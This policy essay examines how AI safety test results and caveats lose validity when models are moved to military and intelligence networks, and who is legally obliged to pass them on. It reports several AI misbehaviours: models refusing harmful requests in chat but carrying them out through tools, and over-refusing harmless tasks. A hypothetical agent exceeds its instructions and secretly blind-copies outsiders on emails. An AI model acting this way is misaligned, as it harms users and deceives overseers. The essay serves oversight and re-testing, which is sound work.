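Adding tools tends to weaken refusals. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rose when it had tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, models sometimes refused a request in words but carried it out with a tool anyway. In the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

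*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. A unit that connects email just in case it is needed may therefore already have changed the agent's behaviour.

Safeguards outside the weights can matter most. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful test tasks when they ran as plain agents. When researchers added a safety step and an explicit way to refuse, without any training, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones, up from none. Someone who installs only the weights would get the model without these safeguards, even if the developer's report gave the refusal rates with them.

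In several of these experiments, the model could still recognise a harmful request after the change, but its threshold for refusing had shifted. *DataShield* (2026) found the same after harmless fine-tuning. An office that re-tests only with harmful requests can therefore mistake a model that refuses everything for a safer one, so every re-test needs harmless requests too.

### Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

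Government users often get a version of a model that the public can't try. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and underwent the same rigorous safety testing as Anthropic's other models, but it includes no results from that testing.

Refusing less is a deliberate change to a behaviour that safety tests measure, so the refusal rates in a public system card can't be assumed to apply to the changed model. The safeguards differ too. According to the California court, the commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. An agency that can see them has evidence about its use of the model that Anthropic lacks.

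Confusing two versions can also lead users to expect fewer refusals than they get. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anyone there who had relied on the description of Claude Gov would have expected fewer refusals. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access suited to the agency's work.

ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon launched on August 31, 2026, is for unclassified work that still needs protection. The Department of War's release lists its security level, Impact Level 5, but no test results. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes a custom product with safeguards in both the model and the platform. Tucker quotes a defence official as saying that engineers had kept it separate from the commercial model. A former official told Tucker that during such preparations the NSA looks for ways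 attackers might get in or the model might get out. The department plans to add features over time, so launch-day test results may soon describe an older configuration.

Public descriptions of Grok for Government concentrate on features. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists auto, fast and expert reasoning modes. A failure rate measured in expert mode may not hold in fast mode, and a user in auto mode may not know which kind of reasoning produced an answer. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that Grok has also cleared Impact Level 5, which is a judgement about protecting data.

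### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Work on Maven, the military data system, moved to other models first. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, according to the same BBC report, as cited in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

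The California court ruled in August that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unlawful. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's petitions in a parallel case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, so some analysts had spent up to two years learning when it refused, which languages it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Claude's weights are no longer on the network. The new models may share some of its faults, but nobody can tell which from experience with Claude.

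*Mind the GAP* suggests how misleading such experience could be. Claude's rate of safe tool calls under its least favourable prompt, 74%, was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's under its most favourable one. A unit that had used careless prompts on Claude without problems could have far more trouble with them on GPT-5.2. The comparison used commercial models, and the versions on classified networks may behave differently.

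The Pentagon now wants several models at once. Vincent quotes Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, as calling reliance on a single model a mistake. Using several is a sensible way to guard against losing a supplier, but it increases the number of records. If an analyst can switch models from a menu, the on-screen warnings have to change to match the selected model.

### Which old findings still count?

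After a change, an office shouldn't keep all of its old findings or throw them all away. It can sort them by separating each figure from the behaviour behind it, and then comparing the installed system with the record's list of changes that void the result:

- If nothing on the list has changed, the figure and the behaviour are both **still valid**.
- If anything on the list has changed, the figure is **void**, because it measured a different set-up.
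- The behaviour is then **unknown** until somebody tests it. Users should assume that a known failure is still there, and should treat a clean result as "not tested".

Statements about what nobody tested remain valid until somebody runs the test.

Suppose the intelligence unit moves agent model 4.1 to a smaller server. It rounds the weights to 4 bits and disconnects the email tool, but keeps the filter, file search and command line. Its old findings would sort like this:

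| Old finding | Status now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 400, filter on, no tools | Void | New precision and tools |
| 30 failures in 400, filter on, all tools | Void | New precision; email removed |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Unknown | Nobody has tested the 4-bit copy |
| The agent sends its work to addresses in the text | Unknown | Email is gone, but the command line may be able to send messages |
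| Nobody tested hostile instructions | Still valid | Nobody has tested them since |

The fourth row is the easiest to get wrong. An engineer in a hurry would take the failure off the list because the email tool is gone, but the agent may have another way to send the message.

### A part that worked on the previous rocket

Rocket engineers have made a similar mistake. The first Ariane 5, launched in June 1996, reused the unit that measured position and movement on Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the unit's software tried to fit a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit number. The value was too large, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket broke up.

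The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, reported in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (July 1996) that the value had stayed small on Ariane 4 because that rocket built up horizontal speed more slowly early in flight. Programmers had therefore left the conversion unprotected, partly to save computing power. Their assumption that the value would stay small amounted to a safety caveat. They had agreed on it, but the source code didn't explain it, and the volume of other documents hid it from outside reviewers.

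The board also found that the unit's specification contained no Ariane 5 trajectory data and that nobody had tested the unit against that trajectory. The project's full simulations used a software stand-in, partly because engineers considered the real unit already qualified. The function that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but it had been kept because it had worked before, much as a team might leave an unused email tool connected to a model.

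The comparison with the rocket is limited because an agent's failures can be harder to catch in testing. A realistic simulation would probably have exposed the rocket's fault on the first run, since the same trajectory produces the same overflow, whereas an agent that fails in 7.5% of tasks can easily pass ten in a row.

### Re-testing at the destination

The Pentagon tests models before it uses them. According to the California court's order, the department and its cloud providers run security tests and independent evaluations each time they deploy a new Claude model. They give the model prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The order gives no results, and it doesn't establish whether a unit repeats any of the tests after changing a prompt or adding a tool.

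To repeat the developer's test without outside help, a unit needs a portable test suite. For agent model 4.1, the suite would contain the tasks, a dummy mail server, the scoring program and the developer's scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists further details that testers should publish, including the exact prompt template, the text generation settings, the order of the items and the rule for combining scores.

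Testers often use a second model, called a judge, to grade the answers, so the suite also needs to include one. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the instructions given to a single judge model, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A local score is comparable with the developer's only if both used the same judge with the same instructions. An air-gapped network can't call a judge that runs on a company's servers, so the developer should choose one whose weights it can ship with the suite.

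People should still read some of the replies. In Kaya's study, an automated judge found harm in 21.1% of one model's replies, while human labelers found it in 38.3%. Much of the difference came from replies that a length limit had cut off.

A short acceptance test can catch a badly wrong installation. Suppose the unit runs 100 of the developer's tasks with the filter off and tools on, where the developer's failure rate was 11%. It should see about 11 failures, and it decides to investigate if it sees 18 or more. This is how often it would investigate:

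| True failure rate on the new network | Chance of 18 or more failures |
|---|---|
| 11%, as the developer measured | About 2% |
| 15% | About 24% |
| 22% | About 86% |

The test is good at detecting a doubled failure rate but poor at detecting a smaller rise, and it assumes the developer's 11% is exact. It would take about seven and a half hours of staff time at the developer's pace. To measure the risk, the unit should then run the same tasks in the configuration it plans to use, since the first run only checks the installation.

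Some units won't be able to do even this. A server too small for the 16-bit weights can't run the original model for comparison with the 4-bit copy, so someone should compare them on the low side before the transfer. A team without a cleared Persian speaker can't grade Persian answers reliably. The developer also has no scores for the unit's classified tasks, but the unit can run those tasks on the day the model arrives and keep the result as a baseline for the next change.

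If no test is possible, the unit can restrict the agent's permissions. For example, requiring a person to approve every outgoing message would stop many of the agent's failures from doing harm, although it would not lower the failure rate.

### A flaw found 60 days later

A record can also go out of date even if nobody changes anything. Suppose that 60 days after the transfer, one of the developer's engineers notices that agent model 4.1 sometimes blind-copies outsiders on emails. The March test had logged only the visible recipients. The old mail server log contains 16 more tasks in which the agent did this with tools on and the filter off. The true count was therefore 60 failures in 400 (15%, with a 95% interval of 11.8% to 18.8%), rather than the 44 in the signed record.

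The developer has to warn everyone who holds the weights, but may not know who they all are. It knows the cloud host and the contractor that received the model directly. The contractor knows its customers, and each agency knows its own networks, some of which are secret. One option is for each holder to warn the next and confirm that it has done so. That takes time, and if one holder doesn't pass the warning on, the holders after it won't receive it.

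The developer can instead send one notice to every eligible security office and include the digests of the affected weights. Each office searches its own systems and doesn't have to tell anyone what it finds. Wider distribution makes it more likely that an attacker reads the notice. Searching by digest also misses fine-tuned copies, because their digests differ, unless the office has kept a record of which model each copy came from.

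The notice is a small unclassified file, so it can pass through a guard or go on the next disk. If a flaw is urgent, the developer could phone a duty officer and give only the notice number.

Next, the isolated network has to stop relying on the old record, even though its signature will still verify. The developer can issue a new version of the signed index that marks the old record as withdrawn, gives the reason and lists its replacement. The network's software should store the highest version number it has accepted and reject any index with a lower one. Otherwise, an engineer who reinstalls the model from an old disk could bring back the figure of 44.

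Staff should keep the withdrawn record, because investigators may later need to know what an official had read before approving the agent. They also have to find every summary that repeated the old figure and check past work. If a unit ran 1,000 tasks a day in that configuration for 60 days, the agent may have sent blind copies in about 2,400 of them.

### Why expiry dates help

A withdrawal notice works only if it arrives. Suppose a disk reaches the network every 30 days with a freshly signed index that is valid for 45 days. The engineer finds the flaw just after the day 60 disk leaves, so the notice should arrive with the next disk on day 90. If the day 90 disk goes missing, the day 60 index expires on day 105, and the staff learn that their records may be out of date. Without an expiry date, the software could go on showing a green tick for years. Expiry depends on the computer's clock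 being right, so somebody on the isolated network must check it.

When the safety records expire, the software could display "safety records out of date since day 105" and require a named official to approve continued use. It need not switch the model off, because a shutdown could be dangerous in the middle of an operation.

Some findings should also expire sooner than others. A failure that testers have seen remains valid while the weights and configuration stay the same, but a clean result becomes less reliable over time because attackers keep inventing new methods. "Nobody got past the filter in 240 hours of trying" might reasonably expire after six months, while "the agent sends blind copies" should stay until a new test replaces it.

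### Machine-readable notices

Software companies already send notices that computers can sort. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard from the industry body OASIS, defines a structured file that lists the affected products, the flaw, the remedy and the notice's revision history. The file can identify a product by its digest. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) adds a statement that gives one of four possible answers on whether a flaw affects a particular product. A supplier can put VEX statements in a CSAF file or in a CycloneDX inventory.

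The four answers fit the blind-copy flaw fairly well:

| VEX status | Agent installation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Model 4.1, filter on, no tools | It has no email tool |
| Affected | Model 4.1, filter off, tools on | Disconnect email until a new version arrives |
| Under investigation | Model 4.1, filter on, tools on | The developer has not tested it |
| Fixed | Model 4.2 | No blind copies in 400 new tasks |

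An isolated network could load such a file, compare it with its own inventory and list the machines that need attention. The "not affected" status is especially useful because it spares staff an investigation, and CSAF requires suppliers to justify it. The intelligence unit would see "under investigation" and know to check its own mail server log, because its count of 30 failures may also have missed blind copies.

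The formats suit ordinary software better than models. Neither has a field for a failure rate, so "60 of 400" would have to go in a free-text note. "Fixed" usually means that a programmer has removed the faulty code, but for a model it means that the failure has become too rare for the test to find. Even if the model completes 400 test tasks without a failure, a busy unit could still see several blind copies a day.

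## Who is obliged to pass safety caveats on?

Even with a format for notices, somebody has to send the notice about agent model 4.1's blind copies. The developer might keep quiet because it worries about sales, the cloud host might assume the developer has told everyone, and the contractor might not want to admit that its product has the fault. In the United States, all three could probably stay silent without breaking any AI-specific law. Most US rules cover what government agencies must write down, and a supplier's duties depend mainly on its contract.

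| Party | What it must document, hand over or report | Where the duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In the EU, the model's capabilities and limitations, for companies that build on it; in California, a public report on each new frontier model | The EU law excludes purely military systems; California's requires test results only for catastrophic risks |
| Cloud host or integrator | What its contract requires, including security rules that Congress has ordered | The security rules concern theft and tampering, not the forwarding of test results |
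| Contractor that tunes the model | What its contract requires | A subcontractor may have no agreement with the government |
| US intelligence agency | An entry in a model registry, and notice of some changes and risks to other agencies | It need not tell the developer |
| US Defense Department | An assessment of each major AI system by January 2028 | Systems with fewer than 500 users a year |

### Developers in Europe, California and New York

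The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to pass on safety caveats. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep its documentation up to date. If a European company put agent model 4.1 into an office product, it could reasonably argue that the developer had to tell it about the blind copies.

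The Act's list of minimum contents is less helpful because it omits test results. It includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, formats and training data. Developers of the most capable models must also record their evaluation results and red-teaming, but that record is for regulators. A developer could give downstream companies every item on the list and still leave out the agent's failure rate.

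Military buyers can't rely on even this, because the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to civilian companies still has to write the documentation, and a military buyer could ask for a copy. A version that exists only on classified networks may have no civilian documentation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means something like help with a biological weapon or a very destructive cyberattack, so this requirement is unlikely to cover an agent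 that sends unwanted emails.

The California law has a better rule on redaction than the EU Act. A company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself, and keep the full text for five years. The EU Act also protects trade secrets, but it doesn't require a developer to tell downstream companies that it has withheld something. An engineer on an isolated network can therefore learn more from a redacted California report, because it at least shows what to ask for.

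New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows California's law closely and treats redactions similarly. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither law requires developers to send the report to their customers.

### Rules for government buyers

A buyer can require documents as a condition of purchase. In a December 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying a language model to obtain at least the following: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad answers. The memo carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so a card could meet the memo's requirements without describing how the model fails on intelligence reports. The order also allows exceptions for national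 security systems, which include the classified networks.

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rulebook for military AI, in November 2024. It makes defence teams responsible for assessing AI and managing its risks throughout its life, and creates senior officers for responsible AI. Because the rulebook is internal, it binds a supplier only if the ministry writes its requirements into the contract.

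### US intelligence agencies and Directive 505

Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence, in 50 U.S.C. 3334m, to set minimum documentation requirements by December 2024 for AI that agencies buy from outside. The Director must also set guidelines for monitoring, retraining and retiring models, and for tracking which other systems a retrained or retired model affects. Agencies are supposed to write down performance objectives they can enforce against suppliers by contract. All these duties fall on the government, so a developer that hands over no test results hasn't broken this law, though it may have broken a contract based on it.

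ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a rule on classifying a model's outputs, and it also gives agencies several ways to pass safety caveats to each other. Suppose the unit with the email fault belongs to one intelligence agency and a second agency wants to use the same agent.

The second agency could look in a central model registry, where every agency must register all its models. The registry has to be searchable across the intelligence community, except for entries that secrecy rules exempt, which can go in separate registries. However, the directive lets the community's chief AI officer decide what an entry contains, so an entry might include the 30 failures in 400 tasks or just the model's name and owner.

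Next, the second agency has to approve the agent for reuse. The first agency's approval isn't enough, because the directive requires each agency to have an approval process and to make sure the AI suits its own use case. An official who takes this rule seriously would ask for the first agency's test record, but the directive doesn't require anyone to supply it.

If the second agency already depends on the first agency's installation, it may get a warning before the agent changes. An agency must give the chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could significantly harm another agency's operations or degrade an assigned intelligence function. It must report unexpected changes as soon as practicable. The chief AI officer then decides whether to tell the other agencies.

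The threshold for giving notice is high. Moving the agent to 4-bit weights might make its refusals less reliable without seriously disrupting anyone's work, so the first agency could decide that it didn't have to give notice. The rule also covers only changes to the AI, so it doesn't apply to a newly discovered fault in an unchanged agent.

Another provision fits the email fault better. It requires the chief AI officer to set up procedures for sharing information within the intelligence community and with the Defense Department, at least when a contractor's AI system shows risks to safety, security or trustworthiness. This would cover an agent a contractor had built or tuned. The directive sets no deadline for these warnings and leaves their contents to the procedures. By contrast, an agency that waives a minimum risk practice must normally report the waiver within three days.

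People who receive intelligence from these agencies must normally be told when AI produced or substantially influenced it, for example by a watermark. The directive doesn't require the watermark to include the model's failure rate, so a reader may know that an AI wrote a summary without knowing how far to trust it.

Most of these duties may not apply to a model that anyone can download for free. The directive exempts AI that is free to the public, if the agency uses it lawfully, on public terms and without modification. An unmodified open-weight model on a secret network could arguably qualify. In December 2025, eleven months after the directive, Congress told the Director to apply the intelligence community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models in classified environments. That law is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly.

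### The Pentagon's deadlines

The main rule for the rest of the military is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. It orders a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including performance standards, test procedures and requirements for documenting how a model was developed. The section doesn't specifically mention known failures or untested uses, but the team may add them if it considers them appropriate.

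Two neighbouring sections deal with security. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy against threats such as tampering and jailbreaks, with standards for testing and monitoring. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that the department must impose on contractors through its purchasing rules. The framework covers both model weights and the software that evaluates a model's trustworthiness, but the section doesn't require anyone to hand over the evaluation results.

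| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team (section 1533) |
| June 16, 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy (1512) and update Congress on the contractor framework (1513) |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices and their gaps (1512) |
| January 1, 2027 | Name offices to lead on different uses of AI (1533) |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework (1533) |
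| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems (1533) |

It isn't publicly clear whether the department met the first three deadlines. The law requires it to brief or report to congressional committees, but not to publish anything. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) had found no public material by June 30 on whether a separate committee on future AI, due in April, existed. They don't say whether the department had set up the assessment team.

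The later deadlines lag behind the military's adoption of AI. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026, 13 months before the framework is due and 20 months before the assessments are due. Claude's use in classified systems began, spread and ended before the framework existed.

The definition of a major system also leaves gaps. A major system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, be connected with an important information system, and not be used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. If agent model 4.1 ran as a separate system for 40 analysts, the department would not have to assess it under this section, even if the analysts used it to choose surveillance targets.

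Department policy also makes it uncertain how much the framework will require of suppliers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) suggests that the framework may therefore be less safety-oriented than the law's wording. Congress may also add to the framework. By July, the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, which would be closer to a duty to record safety caveats.

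### What Anthropic refused and why

Because the law imposes so few duties to pass caveats on, contracts matter more. The best-documented negotiation over such a contract is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the emails and sworn statements became evidence in court.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

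Anthropic wanted a limit on autonomous warfare mainly because it thought Claude could not do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. It also made a claim about the model's behaviour, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email of January 15, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

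The Pentagon argued that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own limits. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. During a missile attack, for example, people could die while officials waited for the company to answer. AFPI, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm.

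The argument about control is strong, but it overstates how much control the contract gave Anthropic. The California court found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Since Anthropic can't monitor or control Claude on the department's systems, officials could have broken the terms without the company knowing.

The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. The law before the California court covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

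The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25, 2026. The majority looked at what a supplier does and not at its motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that this reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

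On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

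### A warning can survive without the restriction

The Pentagon refused Anthropic's restrictions, but anyone at the department can still read the company's warning about reliability in the court's order. The warning, from Amodei's public statement of February 26, was that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". It includes no failure rate, test method or model version, so it's little more useful than a statement that an agent may occasionally exceed its instructions.

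A developer can do better by separating the fact from the rule. For agent model 4.1, the two might read like this:

| Type | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Use restriction | "The department will not let the agent select targets without human approval." |
| Safety caveat | "Nobody has tested the agent on selecting targets. In 400 office tasks with tools on and the filter off, it exceeded its instructions in 60." |

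The second statement is compatible with a contract that allows every lawful use. The department still decides whether to use the agent, and the commander who makes that decision knows that nobody has tested it for the job. Hegseth's January memo requires an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. That clause governs what the department may do with a model and need not limit what the developer writes in the test record.

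The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also seems to allow warnings, since a written warning neither withholds a function nor changes the model's design. A fix may be riskier for the developer. If the developer responded to the blind copies by training a new version that refused more email requests, the department might see the repair as a lost function. This is an inference from the ruling, which did not involve such a case.

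Some developers may still decide that warnings are bad for business. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. An official could mistake the others' silence for evidence that their models are more reliable.

An Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon later cited the question as a reason for distrust. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was asking if the operation was right or if Claude could do the work. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. If a question about ability can look like an objection, staff who know about a model's faults have a reason not to ask.

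To reduce that risk, the contract could state that a safety caveat does not limit the department's rights, that the developer must supply one for every failure it knows about, and that the department won't penalise it for doing so. If the caveats are in their own annex, they won't be deleted when the two sides remove a use restriction.

### Subcontractors and borrowed approvals

A duty in the main contract may not bind the company that knows about a fault. Section 1513 applies to a company that has a contract or other agreement with the Defense Department to develop, deploy, store or host its AI. Suppose a main contractor hires a small firm to tune agent model 4.1, and the firm finds new failures in its own tests. If the firm's only agreement is with the main contractor, the section's definition doesn't cover it. Defence purchasing clauses often require contractors to impose the same terms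 on their subcontractors. The eventual rule could do this too, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to.

The developer can be in the same position. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and the court describes Anthropic's role in deployment as limited to providing the model to the department or a main contractor. Anthropic also had its own agreement with the department, but a smaller developer might not. The department's contract with the host should therefore require the host to collect the developer's safety records and pass them on, along with any later corrections.

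Relying on another agency's approval creates a different gap. Section 1533 requires procedures for the Pentagon to use other federal agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. Another section of the same act promotes the reuse of common AI systems among intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), that section also calls for policies and contract terms to support reuse. Reuse makes sense because repeating a good test wastes the time of cleared staff, who are scarce.

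The second user may rely on the first user's approval without checking what was tested. Suppose a civilian agency approves agent model 4.1 with the filter on and no tools, after seeing 6 failures in 400 tasks. A military office accepts the approval and connects the model to email. The office has met a formal requirement with a test of a configuration it doesn't use. The Pentagon's framework could prevent this by requiring the full test record with any assessment accepted from another agency, and by requiring every difference in configuration or use to be marked "not tested". Directive 505's rule that each agency must judge its own use case is a good starting point.

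The rules are weakest on reporting faults to the developer. Directive 505 requires agencies to respond to unexpected or inaccurate outputs and to tell users how to give feedback, but that feedback goes to the agency. Section 1533 doesn't mention reporting faults to suppliers either. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. It would be surprising if two years of defence and intelligence work had produced no failure worth reporting, though Claude may have worked very well.

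A contract can also fill this gap by requiring the agency to send a bare notice within ten days of confirming a failure, unless a named official certifies that even the notice is classified. The agency would then have to record any decision to withhold the notice, and an inspector with the right clearance could later ask to see that record.
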